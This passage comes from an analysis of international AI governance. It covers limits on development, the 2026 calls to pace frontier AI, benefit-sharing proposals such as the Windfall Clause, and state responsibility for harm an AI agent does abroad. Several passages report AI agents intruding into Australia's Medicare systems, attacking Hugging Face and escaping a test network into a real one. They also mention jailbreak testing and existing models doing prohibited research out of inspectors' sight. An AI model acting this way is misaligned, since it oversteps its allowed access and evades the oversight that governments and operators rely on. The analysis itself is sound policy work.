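| Conditions that the parties write later | Not graded | Not graded | High |

A fixed end date for a limit on development is easy to check, but the danger may be as great on that date as it was at the start, and developers could spend the last year preparing to restart at full speed. The limit could instead end after a period without incidents, but such a period provides little evidence about models more capable than those in use, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose.

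Progress in preparedness is the most accurate condition for relaxing a limit on development, but nobody has settled what would count as progress. In one test that Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none succeeded in every test case. When the challenge opened to the public, several people did so within five days. If a treaty had defined the first result as proof of safety, states would have relaxed the limit too early.

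Finke recommends a five-year agreement. A new organisation would spend that time proposing conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken roughly that long, so a party that saw an outsider start building could leave in time to stay ahead.

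The default outcome when parties disagree may matter more than the conditions themselves. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a government that wants to resume development can block every extension and wait for the agreement to expire. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the opposite problem, because it has no end date and gives the United States and China a veto over any higher limit. Either country could therefore keep the ban in place after the danger had passed. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of parties might be enough, which would weaken both kinds of veto but lead to disputes over who belongs to the group.

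Past treaties offer little guidance, because none of those Finke surveyed states the conditions under which it would end. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of warships, let any party end it with two years' notice after a minimum term. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

A limit on dangerous abilities might avoid the problem. Finke gives the example of restricting systems that can copy themselves without human help. Such a rule could stay in force indefinitely, since it would not stop anyone from building a safe model, however large. But it would depend on capability tests, which have the weaknesses described earlier.

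### Calls to pace development

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development here means AI systems doing AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. The signatories soon numbered more than 1,200 and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

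The statement's signatories ask for the means to slow AI development, but do not yet ask anyone to slow it. A duty would have to specify who must slow down, what event triggers it, who certifies compliance and when the restriction ends. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, makes much the same point. Some signatories have doubts. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a planned response to a panicked one.

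The companies' leaders went further on 12 September, when the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that Amodei proposed embedding independent safety reviewers in companies, coordinating safety standards among democracies and eventually securing global agreements. He wants to pace development "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Outsiders could not tell whether a company had met that standard, because it has no numerical threshold and nobody is designated to judge compliance.

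Anthropic has come closest to accepting a duty to limit development, but only conditionally. According to InfoCom, it has argued that a credible slowdown would require an international agreement that participants could verify. This implies that the company would accept a binding limit if its competitors were bound too, but it remains free until such an agreement exists. Leo Gao of OpenAI gave the reason in a comment quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". An article in Homeland Security Newswire expresses doubt that good intentions will survive the competition, especially while OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to dominate the market before selling shares to the public.

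President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, for fear of losing ground to China. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. That fear is a strong reason not to slow down alone, but a weaker reason to reject a limit that also binds China. Others reject any slowdown because they think it would do harm. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

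### The argument for prohibition

The case for a worldwide prohibition rests on four premises:

1. The harm could be irreversible, so making someone pay afterwards would neither deter nor repair it.
2. Nobody can yet show that a much more capable system is safe.
3. A limit in one country moves the work elsewhere.
4. Governments could check a limit that they shared.

**Irreversible harm.** Compensation could not remedy human extinction because nobody would be left to receive it. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Although these estimates are opinions, not measurements, a 10% risk is far higher than most people would accept when boarding an aircraft.

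Andreessen objects that delay also does irreversible harm, because people die of diseases that better AI might have cured. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million avoidable deaths. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 82 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive, enough to justify nearly 14 years of delay. A reduction of a tenth of a point would justify about 16 months. The case for a ban therefore depends less on the size of the risk than on how much a ban would reduce it. This rough estimate leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for caution, and any benefits of AI other than saving lives, which would weaken it.

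Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute has said present evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The best objection to banning development until safety is proven is that proof may never come, so the ban may never end. Researchers may also need more capable models to learn how to control them. Scher and colleagues want a years-long record of solved safety problems before restrictions are lifted, but a record based on weaker models may not apply to stronger ones.

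Some companies hope to use AI to speed up safety research, which could make a short pause sufficient. Scher and colleagues reply that a system capable enough to do that work might be untrustworthy. Their draft would permit some larger training runs for safety evaluations. That exception is sensible, but it could become a loophole if developers described their next models as safety experiments.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A limit therefore has to cover everyone, and whoever supervises it gains great power. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China could amend the terms for all parties, refuse any training run that needs approval and receive all the information gathered from inspections.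 They would also keep the best existing models while preventing others from building better ones.

Scher and colleagues answer that on the present course, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison is fair if the only alternative is an uncontrolled race, but it does not justify giving two governments so much authority when a 15-member council could supervise the same limits, although a council that size might act more slowly in an emergency.

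**A limit that governments can check.** Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors have something to count. But a fixed cap weakens with time. Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given ability by about three times a year. If that continued for the five years of Finke's agreement, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow a model as capable as one that now takes

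3⁵ × 10²⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

more than twice the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Lowering the cap to compensate would bring it down to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest group that the draft would leave unmonitored, could do that much computation in about three days at full speed.

A lasting cap therefore depends on the ban on research, which is harder to check. Scher and colleagues find it reassuring that few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the necessary skills, and that inspectors could interview them. They wrote in 2025, when it was not obvious that existing models could advance AI research much by themselves. The 2026 employees' statement says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating that research. If the companies are right, a company could use its existing models to do prohibited research with few human witnesses.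 Inspectors would then have to monitor the training of new models and also what existing models do on the same machines that serve the company's ordinary customers.

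## Duties to share the gains

A limit on training would have little effect on most countries today, because they have no frontier developer. But it could leave them buying AI for decades from the few that have one. Some proposals would address this with a duty to share benefits, which would require a company or state to pass part of its gains from AI to people in other countries.

A duty to share the gains from AI would apply even if AI had harmed nobody, whereas compensation is owed only for a loss. If an AI agent shut down a port in Kenya, the port's claim would depend on the damage. Under a benefit-sharing rule, Kenya would receive money even in a year without accidents. A tax also takes part of a company's gains, but the government that collects it spends most of it at home. Charity can cross borders, but the giver chooses the amount and can stop. Dario Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence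 of Technology* (2026) that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Kenya could not sue them if they changed their minds.

### Why share at all

A serious AI accident could harm people everywhere, hardly any of whom would have had a say in building the system. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) objects to a future in which a few companies keep enormous profits after all of humanity has borne the risk.

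People do not choose to bear the gravest risks from AI, but profit is a poor measure of those risks. One company could earn a fortune from harmless software that reads X-rays, while an unprofitable laboratory released a model that helped terrorists. A profit-sharing rule would charge the company and not the laboratory. People abroad also gain from better and cheaper products. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers. The fact that people did not choose these risks is a better argument for safety duties and compensation than for sharing profits.

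*Democratising AI* (2023) argues that the gains from generative AI should be shared because it makes money from common knowledge, in the form of training data that people took centuries to produce. But nearly every invention uses common knowledge, and an engineer who learned physics from library books does not owe the world part of her salary. AI developers copy more than she does, but that gives the people who made the copied works a better claim than humanity in general. Paying people in proportion to what they contributed would also favour rich countries. Nearly half the pages in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use, are in English, so Swahili speakers would get very little.

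A third argument is about bargaining, and it holds even if rich countries owe poor ones nothing. Protection from disasters would give poorer states some reason to join an agreement that only restricts them, but little reason to pay for inspections or to turn away a developer that wanted to build a data centre outside the treaty's reach.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology, and nearly every state joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, because they wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. Sharing the benefits of AI could probably persuade states indifferent to frontier AI to join a similar agreement, but probably not states determined to build it.

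### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal applies only to extraordinary profits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested it, according to the online reference entry *Windfall Clause*. *The Windfall Clause* (O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report, worked out the details. Before anyone knew whether a company would succeed, it would sign a contract promising to give away a rising share of its annual pre-tax profit once that profit passed 0.1% of the value of everything the world produces in a year.

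The table applies the report's illustrative bands to a company that earns $3 trillion in a world economy of $120 trillion, roughly the present size.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share given away | Profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1,080 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,800 billion | $360 billion |
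| Over 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would pay $370.8 billion, about 12% of its profit. Each rate applies only to the profit within its band, so earning more never leaves the company worse off.

No company has ever earned close to $3 trillion in a year. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company, Saudi Aramco, with estimated profits above 0.1% of world output. Google's parent, Alphabet, has since passed that 0.1% threshold, with a net income of about $132 billion in 2025, but it would have owed well under $1 billion under the windfall clause they proposed.

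### Would the promise hold?

Directors of American companies must act in their company's interests, so shareholders might object to such a large gift. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts judge a decision by what the directors could expect when they made it. In their example, a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it did, the clause would cost it about $488 billion a year. But they put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, after discounting future payments by 10% a year.

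The formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1 instead, the usual way to apply a 10% discount rate, gives a cost of nearly $1.1 billion. A large company could still afford that, but the cost rises with the chance of success. At a 20% chance it would be about $22 billion, and a shareholder would have a stronger case against signing. Laboratories are therefore most likely to sign while a windfall still seems unlikely.

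A lawful promise may still be hard to enforce. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, a 2020 critique, the AI safety researcher observes that a company facing a $10 trillion bill could rationally spend almost that much to escape it. If the contract's drafters had a budget of $10 million, the company could outspend them by a million to one. Leike doubts that the spending ratio in any court case has gone much beyond a thousand to one. A reader replied that legal spending has diminishing returns. This is surely right, since a company that has already hired the best lawyers gains little from spending another trillion dollars on its case. It might do better to spend the money lobbying to change the law.

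Breaking the contract could also be cheaper than keeping it. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, considers a developer that sells its technology to an outsider just before the windfall. A court might dismiss the lost payments as "remote speculation", and it would not undo a sale to a good-faith buyer. If the company in the table had an even chance of winning in court, breaking its promise would cost an expected $185 billion, half of what it owed, plus legal fees. The analysis recommends promising shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique.

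Some ways of moving profits are easy to block. The clause can count a corporate group's profits together, and a company may not lawfully pay dividends out of money it owes. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the proceeds of selling the technology would count as profit. But the company in the table could split into 30 separate companies with the same shareholders, each earning $100 billion. None would reach the $120 billion threshold, so they would owe nothing unless the clause bound every successor and added their profits together.

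A company that signs a windfall clause alone may lose investors to a rival that has not signed. Bova, Mueller and Harack (2021) are more optimistic in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. In their mathematical model, firms rarely want to withdraw their support for the clause, even after learning each other's capabilities. However, no major AI laboratory is known to have adopted one.

A treaty could remove the disadvantage by binding all developers at once and having tax authorities collect the money. That would amount to an international tax, which is much harder to negotiate than one company's promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think a well-designed global tax should replace the clause.

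### Who would spend the money

The $370.8 billion would come to about $45 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people, or over $450 for each of the roughly 800 million who live in extreme poverty. The Future of Life Institute has explored a fund that would belong to all of humanity, with a share for everyone. Giving everyone a share is easy to defend as fair, but the money would do more good if it went to the poorest.

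O'Keefe and colleagues want the spending to be effective, accountable, legitimate and acceptable to the companies that pay. Those aims can conflict. A company will sign more readily if it has some influence over the fund, but that would let it decide which countries receive sums larger than their national budgets. A treaty would make payment compulsory, so governments would not need to offer companies that influence. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that sharing the profits would still leave the company in control of the technology.

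### What became of OpenAI's cap

OpenAI came closest to a promise of this kind. In 2019 it created a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company.

OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Investors now hold ordinary shares. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

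Under the new arrangement, the Foundation gains even if the company is only moderately successful, when under the old one it might never have received anything. But it would get much less from an extraordinary success, because most of the profit beyond the investors' old caps now belongs to other shareholders, and all of it would previously have gone to the non-profit. The Foundation also decides where to spend its money, so other countries have no right to any of it.

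### Payments for seabed minerals

Article 82 of the Law of the Sea Convention already requires coastal states to share the benefits of extracting oil, gas and minerals from the part of their continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles offshore. The state pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site. It then pays 1% of the value of production in the sixth year, and one percentage point more each year until the rate reaches 7%. For a site producing $1 billion a year, the state would pay $10 million in the sixth year and $70 million a year from the twelfth. The International Seabed Authority would distribute the money, taking particular account of poorer countries' needs.

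A charge on production is harder to avoid than one on profit, because a company cannot reduce it by reporting higher costs. An AI treaty could similarly require large developers to pay a small percentage of their revenue.

The International Seabed Authority must fairly share the financial benefits of mining the deep seabed beyond any country's continental shelf, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea leaves the rates to later rules. At the end of 2025, governments were still negotiating those rules, and no company had begun commercial mining under a contract with the Authority.

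The International Seabed Authority reserves some promising mining sites for developing countries. The Metals Company explores two of them under the sponsorship of Nauru and Tonga. If it mines there, much of the profit will go to foreign investors. To avoid the same outcome, an AI treaty that reserved computing power for poorer countries would need rules on who could own the companies that used it.

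### Vaccines in return for pathogen samples

The Pandemic Agreement, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in May 2025, would share products as well as money. A country with a dangerous outbreak would quickly provide samples and genetic data. In return, under Article 12, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least 10% of their production and offer the rest of the 20% at affordable prices.

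Governments have not agreed on which companies must take part. The Greek news site LiFO reports in *Ο κόσμος «απροετοίμαστος» για την επόμενη πανδημία καθώς οι χώρες δεν συμφωνούν* that African and other developing countries want to require drug companies to share products developed from pathogens that states provide. Several European countries think this could discourage research and prefer a mix of compulsory and voluntary rules.

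Developed countries have also resisted requiring users of the material to sign enforceable contracts with the WHO, as Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* reports. They want to let users obtain genetic sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymity would make it hard for the WHO to tell which companies owed it vaccines.

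These disputes concern an annex that governments had hoped to finish by May 2026. Countries cannot begin to ratify the agreement without it, as Malay Mail's *Pandemic treaty talks deadlocked, leaving world ‘largely unprepared’, WHO warned* (2026) explains. In November, governments reaffirmed that they would complete the annex for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement would then need 60 ratifications.

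Developing countries can bargain in these talks because drug companies need their samples. They have less to withhold from AI developers, who have already copied much of the public web. They could still offer new data, sites for data centres or cooperation with inspectors. In return, developers could reserve computing power or access to their models for hospitals and universities in those countries. But a developer's home government could cut off either one, as the United States briefly did with access to Anthropic's models.

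### The UN's proposed fund

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to help developing countries acquire skills, data and affordable computing power. He described this amount as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*. It is also less than 1% of the yearly payment in the Windfall Clause example. The fund would help countries use AI but would not give them a share of anyone's profits.

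Contributions would probably be voluntary. Guterres did not propose requiring any state or company to pay, and UN members had asked him only for "voluntary financing options" in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly could instead put the cost into the UN's regular budget, which members must fund, but the UN has no power to charge companies. At current rates, the United States would then owe 22%, or $660 million, and China about $600 million.

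WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reports that Guterres raised the fund again at the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, but that it was still only a proposal. A separate UN-supported network for building AI skills and capacity already had 27 centres in five regions.

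## When a state must answer for a company's AI system

Most of the duties described so far would need a new agreement. But general international law already binds every state, and it may make a government answer for harm that one of its AI companies does abroad. The basic rules are in the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, began work on them in 1955. They are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as a statement of customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as binding.

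Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct, including a failure to act, counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations. If a private company's AI agent breaks into a port in another country, that country could argue either that the break-in was itself the act of the company's home state or that the home state's officials failed to restrain the company.

### When the company's act is the state's own

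Anything a state organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state, even if the work is commercial or an official disobeys orders. State organs include ministries, courts, armies, local councils and the regional authorities of a federal state. If California's failure to enforce its law on frontier developers breached an international obligation of the United States, the federal government could not defend itself by saying that the decision was California's.

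A private body's acts also count as the state's if the law gives it governmental authority and it is using that authority at the time. The usual example is a security firm that runs a prison. The licensed verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act come close, but they could only report and recommend. The case for attribution would be stronger if they could forbid a release.

Finally, a company's acts count as the state's if the company follows the state's instructions or works under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for this in a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had financed, trained and armed the rebels, but the Court did not treat their abuses as American acts, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. A war crimes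 tribunal later preferred a looser test for organised armed groups, but the Court kept its own test in 2007.

A private laboratory normally meets none of these tests. A government does not direct a company's training runs merely by licensing the company, taxing it or buying its products.

A defence contract makes a state responsible for only some of what a company's AI system does. Suppose a ministry pays a laboratory to build an agent that finds weaknesses in computer networks. If the ministry orders the agent into a foreign port's computers, the intrusion is the state's act. If the ministry orders a test on a copy of the port's network and the agent escapes into the real one, it is doubtful that the intrusion can be attributed to the state. A state that gives a contractor lawful instructions does not generally accept the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. Attribution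 would be more likely if the state's officers were directing the test and the escape was an integral part of it.

In a government-run project, the scientists work for a state organ, so their decision to run the agent is the state's act even if they broke the ministry's safety rules. But the rule on disobedient officials was meant for people, and it is less clear how it applies to an agent that does something none of its operators ordered. The sensible answer is to treat the agent as the officials' tool, because a state could otherwise avoid responsibility by automating its work. The injured state would still have to show that the intrusion broke an international obligation.

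### How the duty of due diligence developed

When the laboratory is private, the injured state usually has to base its claim on what the other government failed to do. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, treat due diligence as a standard of conduct found in many separate duties that form a "patchwork". A claimant therefore has to identify what the state had to prevent and how hard it had to try. The decisions that shaped the standard concerned fumes, mines, rivers and the climate.

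Sulphur dioxide from the Trail smelter, a private metal works in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that a state may not permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence clear and convincing. The case shows that a state may have to answer for a private company's pollution. But Canada had agreed by treaty to pay for any damage the tribunal found, so the tribunal did not need to decide whether Canadian officials had been careless.

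The *Corfu Channel* case began in 1946, when two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. In 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the mines, yet had not warned the ships. The Court held that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. It would not infer knowledge from Albania's control of its territory alone, but it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, since a foreign victim can seldom collect direct evidence.

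Coco and Dias interpret the principle as covering harmful acts that a state knew about or should have known about, including those of private persons. This makes *Corfu Channel* more useful for AI than *Trail Smelter*, whose rule was about fumes.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised mills on a shared river without first going through the two countries' joint commission. The Court agreed that Uruguay had broken its duties to notify and negotiate, but Argentina had not proved harmful pollution, and the Court considered a declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy. It also said that due diligence requires a state to adopt rules and enforce them against private operators, and to assess the environmental impact of a project that may do significant harm across a border. In 2015 the Court held that Costa Rica had broken this duty of assessment by building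 a road along a border river without one, although Nicaragua had failed to prove significant harm.

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) combine these duties in one text. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm, or at least to reduce the risk. It must require prior authorisation for a hazardous activity, ensure that the cross-border risk is assessed, and notify and consult the states likely to be affected, though those states cannot veto the activity. If the articles applied to a dangerous training run in the United States, Canada would be entitled to be notified and consulted, but could not stop the run.

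The Commission decided against listing the activities covered, partly because new technology would soon make a list out of date. Its commentary includes activities that rarely cause harm but where the harm could be grave, a description that fits many researchers' view of advanced AI.

The articles never became a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, writes that court decisions have since confirmed the articles' main duties as customary law. He led the Commission's work on them, so he is not neutral about their success, but the decisions he cites support his claim for environmental harm.

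The International Court of Justice's climate opinion of July 2025 is the strongest authority for applying due diligence to companies. The Court advised that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that the standard of care is stringent because the danger is serious. A state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, and the wrongful act is then the state's own failure. It is no defence that many other states contributed to the harm. The opinion is not binding and concerns the environment, but its reasoning about private emitters would readily apply to private AI laboratories if states have a comparable duty to prevent harm from AI.

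### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have such a duty for the gravest risk, human extinction. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Experts disagree about the probability, but nobody can rule it out.
2. The precautionary principle forbids states to use scientific uncertainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective action against serious or irreversible harm. It is a general principle of international law and applies beyond the environment.
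3. Precaution is part of due diligence, so a state breaks its obligations if it ignores plausible signs of such a danger.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to life, including those that come from private companies or from something no human controls.
5. States must therefore assess the risk from AI and regulate its developers.

The second step is the most open to challenge, and Druzin and colleagues themselves cite authorities against it. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and one legal scholar restricts it to the environment. Druzin and colleagues reply that treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety also provide for precaution. These treaties show that states find the principle useful beyond the environment, but they may also show that states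 thought they needed a treaty each time they applied it.

For the third step they rely on the 2011 seabed opinion, which held that a state sponsoring a mining company would fail in due diligence if it disregarded "plausible indications of potential risks". On a weaker interpretation, precaution only permits a state to regulate. Even that would make it easier for a state that banned a risky foreign model to defend itself against a trade complaint. Druzin and colleagues would like to go further and make developers prove that their products are safe, but they accept that this approach lacks enough international support. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court refused to reverse the burden of proof on the basis of precaution.

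The right to life is a better foundation, because it extends beyond the environment and binds almost every state. It does not bind companies directly, but it requires governments to control them. In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul killed 39 people, and the European Court of Human Rights held in 2004 that Turkey had violated their right to life. The court requires states to have rules on the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. In a 2019 comment, the UN Human Rights Committee said that states must exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that they can breach this duty even if nobody dies.

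These precedents are less helpful when the danger is uncertain. An expert report had warned the Turkish authorities about methane two years before the explosion. Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. But the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from superintelligence.

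Another objection, which Druzin and colleagues quote from the legal scholar John McGinnis, is that regulation would give up substantial and certain benefits to avoid a speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues reply that the precautionary principle calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the least expensive way to reach a chosen level of safety, and doesn't require a full comparison of costs and benefits. They add that Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. This is a good defence of inexpensive measures such as testing, but it doesn't establish how much medical progress a government should give up for a small reduction in risk.

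The argument therefore supports a modest duty much better than an ambitious one. A government that had never examined whether AI could kill large numbers of people would struggle to defend its inaction. A duty to license every frontier model is much harder to establish, because human rights courts let states choose how to protect people. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work.

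### Applying the old cases to AI

The Commission's articles on prevention cover only harm done through an activity's "physical consequences", while most AI incidents so far have involved computers and data. The articles would cover harm from a model that helped someone release a pathogen or an agent that opened a dam, but probably not harm from an agent that copied files. Pemmaraju thinks parts of the standard could extend to cyberattacks, but he presents this as a possible development, not settled law.

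The *Corfu Channel* principle avoids the difficulty because it protects the rights of other states, whether or not there are physical effects. But the injured state must then identify which right the intrusion violated. Governments disagree about whether entering a foreign state's computer without damaging anything infringes that state's sovereignty, and international law has no general ban on peacetime spying.

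States also disagree about whether due diligence is binding in cyberspace. Coco and Dias report that Finland, France and the Netherlands have called it an obligation. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general duty, and Britain and Israel have expressed similar doubts. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended that states not knowingly allow wrongful cyber operations from their territory, but only as a voluntary norm. Sceptics can fairly argue that a voluntary norm would have been unnecessary if the duty already existed.

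Coco and Dias reply that international obligations apply to new technologies unless their wording limits them to old ones. This is persuasive in principle, since nobody thinks a state's duty to stop drone attacks from its territory depends on a special treaty. Yet customary law depends on what states accept, and the position of the United States matters because most of the leading AI companies are based there. A one-sentence treaty provision could settle whether these obligations apply to AI.

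A state's duty of due diligence depends on whether it knows, or has reason to know, about the type of danger. It does not have to foresee the
particular harm, just as Albania did not need to know which ship would strike a mine. A government therefore cannot excuse itself merely because neither it nor the developer could have foreseen what an agent would do. It must also assess the risks rather than remain ignorant of them.

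The objection is stronger for countries that only host the machines. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Pemmaraju recalls that developing countries worried about answering for hazards that they had no means of understanding and that a foreign multinational controlled. A small country hosting an American developer's data centre would be in a similar position. Due diligence takes a state's resources and knowledge into account, so a court could expect less of that country than of the United States, but it would still require basic supervision.

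Causation matters most when the injured state wants money. Suppose a licensing law would have prevented three of ten break-ins, but nobody can tell which three. Each victim's break-in would probably have happened anyway, so all ten victims might lose if they had to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, even though the failure to pass the law would have caused three of the break-ins.

Under the 2011 seabed opinion, causation cannot be presumed, but the International Court of Justice has sometimes been more flexible. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm that included killings by other armed groups in a district Uganda had occupied. Uganda had to prove that its lack of vigilance had not caused a given injury there. An occupying army has far more control than an AI regulator, so the precedent may not extend to AI. But a state can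 break its duties to assess or notify without causing any damage, as Costa Rica did.

### Is the United States responsible for the Medicare intrusion?

OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, and there is no public evidence that an American agency instructed or controlled the AI agent that opened Australia's Medicare statistics in June 2026. The company has done work for the US Defense Department, but that would matter only if the department had directed this operation. Australia would therefore have to argue that the United States failed to exercise due diligence.

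| What Australia would have to prove | The intrusion of June 2026 | A similar intrusion in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The United States had a duty that covers cyber harm | Disputed | Still disputed, unless states agree on a rule |
| The intrusion violated Australia's rights | Doubtful, since the agent reached no personal health records | Easier if the agent disrupted a public service |
| The activity was under American jurisdiction | Likely, if the agent ran on American territory | The same |
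| The United States knew or should have known of the danger | Difficult | Much easier |
| It failed to take reasonable measures | Difficult | Depends on what it did after the 2026 incidents |
| The failure caused a loss (for compensation only) | Difficult, and the loss was small | Easier if an obvious safeguard would have prevented it |

Which state Australia should blame could depend on where the computers were. Under the International Law Commission's articles on prevention, the state where an activity takes place has the main duty to prevent harm from it. If OpenAI had run the agent in a Norwegian data centre, the United States could argue that Norway was responsible, even though OpenAI made the decisions in San Francisco.

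On the public evidence, the United States is probably not responsible for the June intrusion. Researchers had warned that agents might get out of control, but the attack on Hugging Face came weeks later, and the government had few public examples of a training run that had harmed outsiders. The argument for American responsibility would be stronger if officials had learned of the intrusion before Australia did and had not warned it, because Albania lost its case largely for failing to warn the British ships. Nothing made public suggests that this happened.

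Repeated incidents would make later ones easier to foresee. By late November 2026, the Hugging Face attack and the Australian intrusions were public, and American agencies had published voluntary practices for incidents of this kind. The United States could hardly call another such incident unforeseeable, so the dispute would be about whether its precautions were adequate.

Australia could point out that those practices and the White House accord are voluntary, and that the 2011 seabed opinion required sponsoring states to legislate. The United States could answer that it never joined the treaty that the opinion interpreted, and that California already regulates frontier developers. But California's law probably would not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion.

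A successful claim over the June intrusion would probably bring Australia a formal finding, an apology and a promise of closer supervision. A claim over an agent that had shut down a hospital could be worth far more.

### Liability without a breach

An AI agent might cripple an Australian hospital even though the United States had properly supervised the agent's developer. Australia would then have no claim under the rules on state responsibility, because the United States would have broken no obligation. An alternative is state liability for lawful activities, which would make a state pay for the harm from a dangerous activity even if the state had done nothing wrong.

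The International Law Commission took up this idea in 1978. Pemmaraju recounts that Julio Barboza, who led the work from 1985 to 1996, at first wanted states to be strictly liable. Opponents objected that the activities in question were lawful. Barboza then proposed that the operator pay regardless of fault, and the state only if it had failed in its duty of due diligence. The Commission later decided to finish the rules on prevention first. Britain, Japan and the Czech Republic wanted it to abandon the work on liability altogether.

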